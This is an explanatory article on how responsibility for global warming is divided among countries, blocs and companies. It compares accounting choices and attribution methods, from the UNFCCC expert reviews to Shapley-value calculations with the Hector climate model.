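For a second review, in Bracknell, England, in 2002, thirteen modelling groups calculated the same reference case. They divided the warming in 2000 from emissions of the three gases between 1890 and 2000 among four regions. According to UNFCCC's 2002 report, ten groups put the share of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, at 40% to 42%, and the other three got 39%, 44% and 47%. The experts called these results preliminary, but the results suggest that models mostly agree once people have decided what to count.

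The experts regarded some of those choices as policy decisions. Brazil's effort was eventually "quietly allowed to die", according to the website Net Zero Climate. The convention still requires countries to report their emissions but not the warming they cause.

### Who the actors are

Suppose a Japanese steelworks burns Australian coal to make steel for a car sold in the United States. The CO2 could be attributed to Japan, where the coal was burned, to Australia, where it was mined, or to the United States, where the car was bought. Skeie, Fuglestvedt and colleagues considered all three methods in *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions to Global Warming* (2017). Each method divides the same total, but adding Australia's share based on extraction to Japan's share based on combustion would count this CO2 twice.

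The climate convention uses territorial accounting, which attributes emissions to the country where they occur. The argument for it is practical, since that country's government can regulate the sources and usually has the data. Fuel exporters benefit because the CO2 from their coal, oil and gas is counted in the totals of the countries that burn it. Evans (2026), in *Russia, Saudi Arabia and Australia are largest CO2 exporters of all time*, names the three countries with the most to lose if emissions were instead attributed to the country that extracts the fuel.

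Consumption accounting assigns the emissions from making traded goods to the countries that import them. This would add only about 2 to 3 percentage points to developed countries' share of CO2, according to Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries*. China's share would fall by 1.1 points, and the US and Japanese shares would each rise by 0.3. The necessary trade data generally start in 1990 and cover only CO2 from fossil fuels and industry. Earlier data might not raise developed countries' share much further, because some of them were the exporters then. In 1890, Great Britain used 19% of its energy to make goods for export.

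Borders and governments also change over a long accounting period. Carbon Brief's *How colonial rule radically shifts historical responsibility for climate change* assigns emissions in colonies to the ruling power. This raises the UK's share of the historical total from 3.0% to 5.1%. The Netherlands' share rises from 0.5% to 1.4%, largely because of forest clearance and other land use in Indonesia under Dutch rule. India's total falls by 15%. The change is proportionally smaller for developed countries as a group. Beynon and colleagues find that the Annex I share of all greenhouse gases since 1850 rises from about half to 55–56%. They consider it as unreasonable to assign all colonial emissions to the ruling power as to assign none, so they would place the right figure somewhere in between.

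The actors need not be countries. The Carbon Majors database attributes emissions to the companies and states that produce fossil fuels and cement, although nearly 90% of the emissions in it come from customers burning the fuel. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's fossil CO2, down from 36 the year before, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. Such a short list makes it easier to seek payment, and Carbon Majors' *2024 Data Update* (2026) discusses lawsuits that rely on the database as evidence. The method benefits drivers and power stations because it attributes the emissions from their fuel use to producers, who can object that they did not burn the fuel.

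A single list can count the same barrel of oil twice if a state oil company reports everything its country pumps and a foreign partner reports its own share of that output. Carbon Majors' *Methodology* corrects for this by reducing the state company's figure to the portion the state owns. The database also counts the fuel a company produces and excludes fuel it buys and resells. For cement, it counts only the CO2 released from limestone, because the kiln's fuel is already counted under a fuel producer.

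The database also needs a rule for mergers and asset sales. A company that buys another takes on its past emissions. When a company sells a single oil field, however, the field's past output stays in the seller's figures and only its later output is removed. Who is assigned the past emissions can therefore depend on whether the deal transfers a whole company or a single field. Mergers could also explain some of the fall from 36 companies to 32, even if control of individual oil fields and mines became no more concentrated.

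An analyst could instead put the coal company, the steelworks and the car buyer into a single account. If the emissions needed all three, each would have a Shapley value of one third, and nobody would count the tonne twice. But the response function would then have to include what the steelworks would have burnt if this mine had never opened. It would probably have burnt coal from another mine, in which case the first mine was not necessary and its share should be smaller.

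Annex I countries have 17% of the world's population but account for about half of historical emissions, so developing countries often prefer figures per person. Beynon and colleagues accept that these matter for fairness but reject cumulative emissions per person as a way to divide a bill. Under that method, a country of one million people and a country of one billion with the same emissions per person would pay the same amount, so each citizen of the small country would pay a thousand times as much. National totals also combine the emissions of rich and poor people. Beynon and colleagues cite an Oxfam estimate that the richest 1% of people worldwide caused 17% of CO2 emissions in 2023 through their consumption, about twice as much as the poorest half.

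### Which gases, and whether to count land use

Beynon and colleagues compared the main emissions datasets under several definitions of what counts. The warming figures come from Jones and colleagues' *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions* (2025), a dataset covering CO2, methane and nitrous oxide up to 2024.

| What the account includes | Annex I share, 1850–2024 | Annex I share, 1990–2024 |
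|---|---|---|
| CO2, without land use | 62% | 46–48% |
| All greenhouse gases, with land use | 49–51% | 36–39% |
| Warming from three gases, with land use | 46% | 33% |

Land use here mainly means CO2 from clearing forests and draining peat, minus the CO2 that regrowing forests take up. Including it lowers the Annex I share of CO2 emitted since 1850 from 62% to between 51% and 54%. Adding the other gases lowers the share a little more. A broader account therefore reduces the share of industrialised countries and raises that of countries with much deforestation or livestock. These figures are lower than many people expect. Most of the colleagues and contacts in a straw poll by Beynon thought that the 23 richer countries with a formal duty to provide climate finance had emitted more than 75% of all greenhouse gases since 1850. The datasets put those countries' share at 36–39%.

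Methane, nitrous oxide and CO2 from land use also warm the planet, which is a reason to count them alongside CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, but measurements of them are much less certain. The IPCC's margins of error, which Beynon and colleagues quote, are 8% for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, 30% for methane, 60% for nitrous oxide and 70% for CO2 from land use. Counting land-use emissions only from 1850 also raises a problem of fairness, because Europeans had cleared much of their forest long before then.

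Estimates of emission shares vary less between datasets than estimates of totals. Estimates of cumulative CO2 including land use differ by nearly 30%, while estimates of the Annex I share differ by about three percentage points. This is partly because some errors offset each other. For Annex I emissions between 1850 and 1870, one dataset has 21.9 billion tonnes from fuels and other sources and 33.2 billion from land use, while another has 13.4 and 43.7 billion. Their totals are much closer, at 55.0 and 57.2 billion. These errors would not offset each other in an account that charged foresters and coal burners separately.

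Adding up different gases requires an exchange rate, usually the global warming potential, which compares the heat a tonne of a gas traps over 100 years with the heat a tonne of CO2 traps. By this measure, a tonne of methane counts as 27 to 30 tonnes of CO2, although methane lasts only about a decade in the air and CO2 persists for thousands of years.

Sulphate particles from burning coal are harder to account for because they cool the planet. If the account includes them, a country can reduce its share of warming by emitting more of this pollutant. The Bracknell experts reported that cooling effects changed the results significantly in some tests. They still wanted aerosols in the models, because a model without them cannot reproduce measured temperatures. An analyst may have to include a cause in the response function without charging or crediting anyone for it.

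### The start and end dates

Emissions from before the start date stay in the model but are not attributed to any actor, so a later start date favours countries that industrialised early. In an example from the 2002 report, moving the start date from 1890 to 1950 cut the OECD's share of warming in 2000 from 40% to 36%. Asia's share rose from 25% to 27%, and the shares of the other two regions rose by one percentage point each.

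More recent figures show the same pattern. Beynon and colleagues find that developed countries' shares decline only slightly as the start date moves from 1850 to the 1950s. Annex I countries' share falls more steeply for start dates after the 1970s, and a 1990 start lowers their share of all greenhouse gas emissions from about half to 36–39%. Around 40–45% of all emissions since 1850 have occurred since 1990, a period when emissions fell in most rich countries and rose rapidly in many developing ones.

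Beynon and colleagues favour 1850 as the start date for judging historical responsibility, because starting in 1990 leaves out more than half of the emissions. But the Bonn experts considered national data on all the gases reliable only from 1990. People who think blame requires knowledge also prefer a late date. Beynon's earlier work used 1979, when debates at the UN General Assembly showed a clear jump in awareness of the problem.

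A compromise is to give early emissions less weight, or to count only emissions from a fixed number of recent years. *Countries' contributions to climate change* tested a deduction for emissions that meet basic needs and a discount for technological progress, on the reasoning that early emitters had less efficient machines. It also added projected emissions up to 2020. Under some combinations of choices, the developed countries' share was as high as 80%.

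The start date is harder to apply to a short-lived gas such as methane. A steady flow of methane mostly replaces methane that is breaking down, so it adds little further warming, whereas a rising flow adds a lot. Jones and colleagues therefore use a method called GWP*, which compares each year's methane emissions with those of 20 years earlier, so the version of their account that starts in 1991 needs emissions data from 1971. This method attributes little of the warming since 1991 to a country whose cattle herds were already large and stable in 1971, and much more to a country that built up the same herds later. The 1991 start date leaves out the warming that the first country's herds had already caused.

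The end date matters because the shares are still changing. Between 1992 and 2021 the OECD countries' share of warming fell from 47% to 40%, and the combined share of Brazil, South Africa, India and China rose from 17% to 23%, according to CORDIS's *Identifying the culprits of global warming since pre-industrial times*. If the account also includes future emissions, early emissions matter less. In the 2002 example, under a high-emissions scenario to 2100, the OECD's share of warming in 2100 was 26% or 27% whether the account began in 1950 or 1890.

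### The indicator

Brazil chose temperature because it thought emissions were the wrong measure of responsibility. In the scenario it used, developing countries' annual emissions would catch up with those of Annex I countries in 2037, but the warming they had caused would not catch up until 2147. A treaty based on annual emissions would therefore have shifted the main burden to developing countries more than a century earlier than one based on warming.

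A temperature indicator is less favourable to developing countries than cumulative emissions. As the table shows, Annex I countries have a smaller share of warming than of emissions since 1850, because most of the heating effect of their early methane has faded. Whether a country gains from a temperature indicator depends on which indicator the other negotiators want instead.

The experts at Bracknell compared nine indicators along the causal chain, from cumulative emissions through concentrations and radiative forcing to temperature and sea level. They wanted an indicator that was close to the actual impacts of climate change, easy to understand and certain. Emissions are the easiest to calculate but the furthest from the impacts. Indicators closer to the impacts are less certain, because each step along the chain adds a calculation with its own error. The experts didn't settle on a preferred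 indicator. The earlier meeting in Bonn had noted, however, that some errors shrink along the chain. For example, a mistake in a country's methane emissions for 1900 hardly affects today's temperature.

Methane from 1900 counts in full in a total of cumulative emissions, but it barely counts in a measure of today's concentrations, because almost none of it remains in the air. The experts called this "backward discounting" and could not say how much of it was appropriate. It reduces uncertainty, because the oldest data are the worst, but it leaves out any damage the old methane may have done before it disappeared.

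Some governments thought Brazil's proposal should have included the rate of warming, an indicator that gives more weight to recent emissions and so favours countries that industrialised early. Sea level, by contrast, keeps rising long after emissions stop, and only a small part of the eventual rise is visible today. In IOP Publishing's *Simple climate change contribution measure remains elusive*, Skeie points out that sea level, extreme weather and the cost of damage could be more relevant to policy than temperature but are much harder to calculate and attribute.

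### The evaluation date

The evaluation date is the date at which the analyst measures the effect, and it can be much later than the last emission in the account. A reason to choose a late date is that the climate responds slowly, so recent emissions have not yet had their full effect. In another example from the 2002 report, emissions run from 1890 to 2000 and then stop. The four regions' shares of the resulting warming depend on when one looks:

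| Warming measured in | OECD | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 41% | 24% |
| 2050 | 46% | 19% |
| 2100 | 47% | 18% |
| 2500 | 49% | 17% |

The OECD's share rises by eight percentage points in this example, even though no one emits anything after 2000. Most of the change comes in the first 50 years, as methane breaks down and the longer-lived gases remain. Asia had emitted relatively more methane, so a later evaluation date lowers its share and raises the OECD's. A late date suits an account of long-term harm, but it gives almost no weight to a heatwave that methane made worse in 2010.

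A late evaluation date also requires an assumption about everyone's future emissions. Henrie (2026), in *Centuries of global heating from Carbon Majors*, ran a simple climate model to the year 2500 to estimate the warming from the past emissions of 178 fuel and cement producers. In a low-emissions future, less of the producers' CO2 remains in the air, but it causes more warming because forcing depends on the logarithm of the CO2 concentration. The warming attributed to a coal company in 2200 can therefore be higher because others cut their emissions. *A future perspective of historical contributions to climate change* likewise finds that historical emissions matter more for future warming when countries cut emissions strongly.

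### One number or many

Skeie and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct answer to how much each country has contributed, because the choices affect even the ranking of countries and some of the choices are ethical. They want researchers to publish a range of results showing how the contributions vary with the choices. In the first table above, the Annex I share runs from 33% to 62%, whereas the four division methods that the 2002 report compares for large regions give OECD shares within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

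A range of results fits the Paris Agreement of 2015 better than it would have fitted Brazil's plan. Brazil expected governments to agree on one formula that would set everyone's target. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, and Skeie and colleagues think countries can use the calculations to work out and justify a fair contribution. But each government may quote whichever end of the range suits it. A court or a compensation fund would still need a single figure. Agreeing on the dates, gases and indicator before anyone has seen the results would at least make it harder to choose them to get a preferred answer.

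## Choosing a rule: what the climate experts compared

Governments that agree on the actors, gases and dates still need a rule for dividing the warming. The 2002 UNFCCC report describes five methods that the experts at Bracknell discussed: marginal, proportional, residual, differential and time-slicing. The differential and time-slicing methods take account of who emitted first, unlike the simplest forms of the other three.

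The two-emitter example can show the difference if A emits its 9 units first and B adds its 16 later. The effect is still the square root of total emissions, so their combined effect is 5.

### Methods that ignore who came first

The marginal method assigns every unit the slope of the curve at the present total, as marginal-cost pricing does. This gives A 0.9 and B 1.6, which together account for only half of the effect. The normalised version multiplies both shares by the same factor so that they sum to the whole effect, giving A 1.8 and B 3.2.

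The proportional method gives the same figures without calculating a slope. These figures are also the Aumann–Shapley shares, because the effect here depends only on total emissions. The method assigns early and late emitters the same effect per unit emitted.

"Residual method" is another name for the leave-one-out share. Several groups at Bracknell had used it because it is easy to apply with existing climate models. The shares of 1 and 2 don't sum to 5, and although scaling them up to 1.67 and 3.33 fixes this, the result still depends on how the analyst groups the emitters. If B reports as two actors with 8 units each, their leave-one-out shares are 0.88 each, and after scaling A's share rises from 1.67 to 1.82 even though nobody's emissions have changed. The experts recommended against the method because there are alternatives without these defects.

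The grouping problem fades when all the actors are small. Removing a small emitter moves the total along a stretch of the curve so short that it is almost straight, so the leave-one-out share nearly equals the marginal effect. Later researchers relied on this, at least implicitly. In *Contributions of individual countries' emissions to climate change and their uncertainty*, Höhne, Blum and colleagues (2010) calculated the warming from 192 countries with five climate models. They list the normalised marginal method for all five, but describe subtracting each country's emissions from the global total, which is a leave-one-out calculation. The UK Met Office group came closer to the true marginal effect by scaling down each country's forcing before the run and scaling the result back up.

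The two calculations differ little for a single country. On the logarithmic curve for CO2, at about 380 parts per million, the leave-one-out share of a country responsible for 20 of those parts is about 3% larger than its share calculated from the slope. For a bloc responsible for 60 parts, it is about 9% larger.

### Methods that follow history

Ian Enting, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposed both the differential and the time-slicing methods. The differential method divides each year's change in the effect according to how much each emitter's gas in the air changed that year. A raised the effect from 0 to 3 and B raised it from 3 to 5, so A's share is 3 and B's is 2. Enting (1998), in *Attribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Concentrations and Radiative Forcing*, gives the general formula for radiative forcing:

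$$F_j(t) = \int^{t} \frac{\partial f}{\partial C}\,\frac{\partial C_j}{\partial t'}\,dt'$$

Here $C_j$ is the part of the gas in the air that comes from emitter $j$, $C$ is the total, and $f$ converts concentration to forcing. As under the Aumann–Shapley rule, the shares sum to the total effect because the emitters' parts sum to the whole change at every moment.

The two formulas differ only in the path they follow from zero to the present. The differential method uses the path the atmosphere actually took, while the Aumann–Shapley rule uses a hypothetical one along which every emitter's contribution grows in the same proportion. They would give the same result if all countries had kept constant shares of the gas in the air throughout history. But Britain industrialised a century or more before South Korea, so most of the gas at the start of the historical path is British.

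Bodeker and Manning, in *Assessment of Regional Contributions to Past and Future Athropogenic Climate Change*, applied the differential method to four world regions. They attributed each year's change and then scaled the regional responses to match the total. In their model, the OECD countries' share of the attributed warming peaked at 47.6% in 1942 and falls below 30% by 2100 under a high-emissions scenario.

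The Bracknell experts also recommended against this method because it can produce paradoxical results. Their report gives no example, but Enting's formula produces one as soon as gas decays. Suppose A's 9 units disappear while B's 16 remain. The effect falls from 5 to 4, and the method subtracts that 1 from A's share, leaving A and B with 2 each. All the remaining gas is B's, but the method still attributes half the effect to A. If B's gas then disappears too, the effect falls from 4 to 0, and the method subtracts that 4 from B's share. It then attributes 2 units of forcing to A and −2 to B, although no gas remains.

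This happens because A's gas entered the air when the curve was steep and left after B's gas had made it flatter, so the effect attributed to A fell less when the gas left than it had risen when the gas entered. Short-lived methane would cause such errors in practice.

Time slicing keeps the historical order and avoids this paradox. According to the 2002 report, it treats the effect of a gas, once emitted, as independent of what others emit later. One way to do this is to run the model with all emissions up to a given year and none afterwards, then again with emissions stopping a year earlier. The difference between the runs is the effect of that year's emissions, which is divided among that year's emitters in proportion to their emissions. The yearly effects sum to the total. A century of emissions takes about a hundred runs, which fits the experts' remark that the method needs additional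 computing power.

In the example, time slicing at first gives A a share of 3 and B a share of 2, as the differential method does. But once A's gas has decayed, a run with only A's emissions shows no remaining effect, so A's share is 0 and B's is 4.

Time slicing also keeps later emitters from changing the shares of earlier ones. Suppose that, before any gas has decayed, a third emitter adds 11 units and raises the total to 36 and the effect to 6. A keeps its 3 units of effect, B keeps its 2 and the newcomer gets 1. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, the newcomer's emissions would reduce A's share from 1.8 to 1.5. The 2002 report notes the same advantage for warming at a future date. The choice of scenario for future emissions does not affect a time-sliced result, but it can change the results of the other methods. With time slicing, a coal company's account for 2200 would no longer depend on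 whether other emitters cut their emissions.

### When the date of a tonne matters

The proportional and normalised marginal methods agree with the Aumann–Shapley rule only when everyone's emissions affect the outcome through a single total. They still agree when gas simply decays. If half of A's gas has gone, the analyst can count half of A's emissions and share the effect in proportion to what remains. Warming is harder to divide because it builds up over many years of forcing, and the atmosphere was at a different point on the forcing curve in each year.

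A small example with a logarithmic curve shows what goes wrong. Suppose the pre-industrial amount of CO2 is 1 unit. A adds 1 unit at the start of the first period, which doubles the amount, and B adds 2 units at the start of the next, which doubles it again. Each doubling adds 1 unit of forcing and no gas decays, so forcing is 1 in the first period and 2 in the second. Warming at the end is their sum, 3.

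| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to emissions | 1 | 2 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Normalised marginal | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Differential or time-slicing | 2 | 1 |

Sharing by emissions does not account for the first period, when only A's gas was in the air. The Aumann–Shapley rule gives A all of that period's forcing and a third of the second period's. The normalised marginal method gives A slightly more because it uses only the curve's final slopes, and the final slope is twice as large in the first period as in the second. The Aumann–Shapley rule also averages over lower levels of emissions, where the slopes are closer together.

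For real emissions, Enting, in *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, a set of later lecture slides, writes the marginal method with a separate price for every year. (The slides call it differential attribution, but it is the marginal method of the 2002 report.) Written as a sum over years, country $j$'s share before scaling is

$$T_j = \sum_t S(t)\,E_j(t), \qquad S(t) = \frac{\partial T^*}{\partial E(t)}$$

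where $E_j(t)$ is what the country emitted in year $t$, $E(t)$ is what everyone emitted that year, and $T^*$ is the warming on the evaluation date. The price $S(t)$ is the same for all countries, so the analyst can calculate it once and apply it to each country's record. It is low for the last few years before the evaluation date because their emissions have had little time to warm the planet.

The Aumann–Shapley share has the same structure with an averaged price:

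$$\phi_j = \sum_t E_j(t) \int_0^1 S_s(t)\,ds$$

Here $S_s(t)$ is the price that would apply if everyone's emissions in every year had been a fraction $s$ of their actual level. An analyst who can already calculate $S(t)$ would only have to repeat the calculation at several values of $s$.

A simpler method, considered in Enting's 1998 paper, divides each year's forcing in proportion to how much of the gas in the air that year came from each emitter. In the example, this gives A 1 unit for the first period and two thirds of a unit for the second, which is exactly the Aumann–Shapley share. The two methods agree whenever the step from concentration to forcing is the only nonlinear one. A modeller who applies the proportional method at that step, and carries the results through an otherwise linear model, is therefore using the Aumann–Shapley rule without calling it that. The methods give different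 results if the model also includes the oceans' weakening uptake of CO2, because the concentration is then no longer a simple sum of the emitters' parts.

### Early and late emitters

Enting illustrates the dispute over history with two groups of countries. The early group raises CO2 steadily for 50 years and then cuts its emissions just enough to hold its part of the concentration constant. The late group then starts emitting and continues the rise at the same rate. If the early group takes CO2 from 280 to 420 parts per million and the late group takes it from 420 to 560, the standard logarithmic formula gives a total forcing of 3.71 watts per square metre.

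Dividing this forcing in proportion to concentration assigns 1.85 to each group. The differential method assigns 2.17 to the early group and 1.54 to the late one. Late emitters can argue for the differential method by pointing out that their gas added only 1.54 to the existing forcing. Under the proportional method, the amount assigned to the early group also falls from 2.17 to 1.85 as the late group pollutes, even though all of the early group's gas is still in the air.

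Early emitters can reply that a molecule of CO2 from 1900 absorbs as much heat today as one from 2000. Either group alone would have caused a forcing of 2.17, so the groups differ only in when they emitted. The Aumann–Shapley rule is consistent with this argument because its hypothetical path puts no emitter first. The better answer depends on the purpose of the account. A rule that follows history suits a register in which past entries should stay fixed, but it is harder to defend for dividing responsibility for the present state of the atmosphere.

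Poorer countries would not always gain from a rule that follows history. UNFCCC's 2001 review noted that nonlinearity changes the shares of early and late emitters, but different parts of the climate system shift those shares in different directions. In *Responsibility for past and future global warming*, den Elzen, Schaeffer and Eickhout (2003) found that including the nonlinear carbon cycle generally raised the contributions of countries outside Annex I. This is probably because more of each later tonne stays in the air as natural uptake weakens. Saturation had a smaller, opposite effect, which grew over time until the two almost cancelled near the end of the 21st century.

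Following the historical order of emissions favours early emitters when the curve bends upward. If damage is the square of total emissions, and A emits 1 unit before B emits 2, the differential method assigns 1 unit of damage to A and 8 to B. The Aumann–Shapley rule assigns 3 and 6. A government that prefers the historical order for dividing forcing may therefore oppose it for dividing damage.

### How much the choice changes

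The 2002 report includes one comparison of the methods, in which CSIRO calculated each region's percentage share of the warming in 1990 from emissions of CO2, methane and nitrous oxide since 1890. The marginal method has no separate column because the report treats its normalised version as identical to the proportional method.

| Region | Residual | Proportional | Differential | Time-slicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
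| OECD | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 42.1 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 12.9 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Asia | 25.8 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 26.1 |
| Africa, Latin America and Middle East | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

No region's share varies by more than half a percentage point. The experts warned that the differences look small because the calculation has only four large groups, and that they could matter more for smaller units. They discussed the methods at length but could not agree on one.

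Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven methods and judged two of them, the marginal and the time-sliced, best suited to attributing climate change. The results typically differed by up to a few per cent, with the largest differences for regions whose emission histories departed most from the average. This is to be expected, because the choice between the historical path and the hypothetical one makes little difference for a region whose emissions have always grown in step with everyone else's. It matters more for an early industrialiser such as Britain, or a country that industrialised rapidly in recent decades.

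Trudinger and Enting found that varying only the attribution method typically produced about a fifth of the spread in shares of warming in 2000 that they got when they also varied the models, forcing agents, feedbacks and other assumptions. By comparison, den Elzen reports in *Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* that counting only fossil-fuel CO2, instead of all the Kyoto gases, raises the OECD share by 21 percentage points and lowers Asia's by 14.

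A poor model can also do more harm than a poor rule. Enting tested the temperature step in Brazil's original model by assuming that each country's emissions had always grown at its 1950–1980 rate. Compared with a more realistic approximation, Brazil's version overstated the warming from slowly growing emissions like Britain's by a factor of almost 3 and understated the warming from fast-growing ones like South Korea's by a factor of almost 2.

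These comparisons justify putting more effort into data and models than into choosing a rule when attributing warming to large blocs. They are less reassuring for systems with stronger interactions. In the $xy^2$ example, the Shapley value assigns X 6 of the 12 units, while the Aumann–Shapley rule assigns it 4.

### Dividing warming among causes

Climate modellers also have to divide warming among physical causes. About three million years ago, in the Pliocene, the oceans were some 2.5 to 3.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, partly because there was more CO2 and partly because the ice sheets were smaller. The two causes interact, so their separate effects do not sum to the total. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues, in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, compare ways of dividing such a total and test them for four properties:

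- uniqueness, which means that the method gives a single answer
- symmetry, which means that explaining why the Pliocene was warmer gives the same figures as explaining why the pre-industrial world was colder
- completeness, which for them can include a separate interaction term
- purity, which means that no such term is left over

The simplest method changes one cause at a time and records what each change adds. It is complete, symmetric and pure, but it is not unique, because the result depends on whether the ice or the CO2 changes first. A 1993 method by Stein and Alpert gives each cause its stand-alone share and puts the remainder into an interaction term. It is complete and unique, but the interaction term means it is not pure. It is also not symmetric, because starting from the Pliocene state turns the stand-alone shares into leave-one-out shares.

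Lunt's earlier method, from 2012, averages a cause's effect over every combination of the other causes. This has all four properties for two causes but lacks completeness for three. Suppose three causes produce 12 units of warming together and none in any smaller combination. Adding a cause then has an effect in only one of the four combinations of the other two, so each cause gets 3 units. The shares add up to 9, which leaves 3 units unassigned.

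Lunt and colleagues extend each of the older methods so that it has all four properties for any number of causes. Their linear-sum method averages the one-at-a-time results over all orders. This average is the Shapley value, although they derive it without game theory. Their shared-interaction method divides each interaction term equally among the causes involved. They show that the two methods agree for up to four causes and conjecture that they agree for any number.

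The conjecture is correct. In any order, an interaction appears only when the last of the causes involved is switched on. Each of those causes is equally likely to be last, so averaging over the orders divides the interaction equally among them. The third extension, the scaled-residual method, makes the 2012 method complete, so the Shapley value is not the only method with the four properties.

All of these methods treat a cause as either fully on or fully off. Lunt and colleagues use only two settings because intermediate ones would take more model runs. The Aumann–Shapley rule needs intermediate settings because it follows all the causes as they increase together. It also has the four properties when the response is smooth. Running its straight path backwards gives the same shares with the opposite sign, so the rule is symmetric as well as complete.

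### The rules compared

The shares in this table assume that A emits 9 units and then B emits 16, with a square-root effect and no decay. If a method's shares do not sum to the total, the table shows them scaled so that they do. The last column shows whether an emitter's share can change because others emit later.

| Method | A's share | B's share | Complete | Changed by splitting an emitter | Changed by others' later emissions |
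|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.8 | 3.2 | After scaling | No | Yes |
| Proportional | 1.8 | 3.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Residual (leave-one-out) | 1.67 | 3.33 | After scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Differential | 3 | 2 | Yes | No | Only if gas decays |
| Time-slicing | 3 | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aumann–Shapley | 1.8 | 3.2 | Yes | No | Yes |

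## Computing shares of warming with the Shapley value

Researchers only recently applied the Shapley value to countries' contributions to warming, and it was not among the five methods discussed at Bracknell. Wheatley used it to divide the warming from 1851 to 2022 among countries, paying particular attention to those that emit a lot of methane.

### From emissions data to shares

The calculation starts from the Community Emissions Data System, a database of each country's emissions of CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, methane, nitrous oxide and air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. It lacks methane and nitrous oxide data before 1970, so for earlier years Wheatley assigned each country its 1970 share of an estimated global total. In the open peer review of Wheatley's paper, one reviewer asked how much such uncertain data mattered. Wheatley added a test to the published version, which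 found that raising or lowering New Zealand's early methane emissions by 25% changes the warming attributed to the country in 2022 by less than 1%, because almost all of that methane has left the air.

The response function is Hector, a simple climate model described in detail in *Hector V3.2.0* (Dorheim, Gering and colleagues, 2024). Hector takes 37 series of emissions, calculates the concentrations of gases and particles, adds up their effects on radiative forcing and turns the total into a temperature. It also tracks carbon moving between the air, the land and the oceans. A run covering 550 years takes about half a second on a laptop. To find the warming from any group of countries, the analyst runs the model without everyone else's emissions.

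Nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases or how strongly aerosols cool it. Wheatley therefore tried many combinations of Hector's parameters and kept 256 that reproduced the observed 2003–2022 warming of 1.03 ± 0.08°C. Errors can still cancel, because a combination that overstates aerosol cooling can match the observations if it also overstates the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. The observations therefore constrain the sum of the shares more tightly than the split between a cattle farmer, who emits methane, and a coal burner, who emits sulphur as well as greenhouse gases.

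Computing an exact Shapley value for 200 countries is impractical, because each additional player doubles the number of runs. Even 30 players would take one processor about 17 years per setting at half a second per run. Wheatley instead used 14 UN negotiating blocs as players, plus international shipping and aviation. A country that belongs to several blocs counts only in the smallest. Brazil, for example, is grouped with Argentina and Uruguay, which leaves only China, India and South Africa in the bloc called BASIC.

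With fifteen players, the calculation requires 32,768 runs per setting, or 8.4 million for all 256 settings, which took 154 hours on a 64-core machine. Each setting yields a set of shares that sum to the warming in that setting, and the spread between settings gives the margins of error. *Data repository for "Methane and the Warming Blame Game"* (Wheatley, 2025) provides the bloc memberships, settings and resulting shares, so others can check the calculation or change the blocs.

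### How far leave-one-out falls short

The table gives selected results in thousandths of a degree Celsius. The percentages are medians over the 256 settings, so they do not exactly match the averages beside them. The figures for the three single countries come from a second calculation, in which Wheatley separated those countries from their blocs.

| | Shapley value | Leave-one-out share | Difference | Shapley value with land use |
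|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella Group (the US and other industrial countries) | 280 | 271 | −3.3% | 336 |
| European Union | 119 | 116 | −2.7% | 121 |
| China, India and South Africa | 111 | 110 | 0% | 141 |
| Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay | 39 | 34 | −11.1% | 92 |
| Arab States | 38 | 35 | −8% | 41 |
| Bolivarian Alliance | 18.1 | 15.6 | −14% | 26.2 |
| All 15 players | 762 | 739 | −3.2% | 1,050 |
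| New Zealand | 2.30 | 1.98 | −13.8% | 3.68 |
| Ireland | 1.81 | 1.65 | −8.6% | 1.93 |
| Uruguay | 1.34 | 1.15 | −14% | 1.93 |

Leave-one-out shares fail to assign 23 thousandths of a degree, about 3% of the warming. Another reviewer complained that the paper did not explain why a gap of this size matters for policy. The published paper notes that the gap equals the warming from about 50 billion tonnes of CO2, far more than most countries have ever emitted. The gap is smaller than the margin of error on the total, which is 106 thousandths, but that margin mostly reflects uncertainty that affects both methods alike. For Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, the share is uncertain by about 10%, but the difference between the two methods is 11.1%, give or take only 0.4.

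Most of the shortfall is in methane-caused warming, which Wheatley estimates from the totals that leave-one-out understates by about 20%. Methane caused 71% of New Zealand's warming, so if the whole 13.8% shortfall comes from methane, leave-one-out understates methane's contribution by about a fifth. The same calculation gives 18% for Uruguay and 23% for Ireland.

The square-root formula for methane gives nearly the same answer. If today's concentration is 1, the concentration in 1850 was about 0.42. A small emitter's leave-one-out share reflects the slope of the curve at 1, while its Shapley value is close to the average slope between 0.42 and 1. The ratio of the two is

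$$\frac{1/2}{(1-\sqrt{0.42})\,/\,(1-0.42)} \approx 0.82$$

so leave-one-out comes out about 18% too low.

The 20% does not apply to methane as a whole. Wheatley puts all methane-caused warming at about 0.5°C, and a fifth of that would be about 0.1°C, but only 0.023°C is missing. Aerosols explain part of the difference because they cause an error in the opposite direction. The gap grows from 3.2% to 3.9% in the half of the settings with weaker aerosol cooling.

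*A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions to the Paris Agreement* (Li, Pelz and colleagues, 2025) closes the gap by raising the leave-one-out shares of 195 countries by the same percentage. Applied to the table, this scaling works well for the Umbrella Group, whose share rises from 271 to 279. But New Zealand's share rises only from 1.98 to 2.04, which is still 11% below its Shapley value. Scaling restores completeness, but it assigns some of methane's missing warming to countries that emitted mostly CO2.

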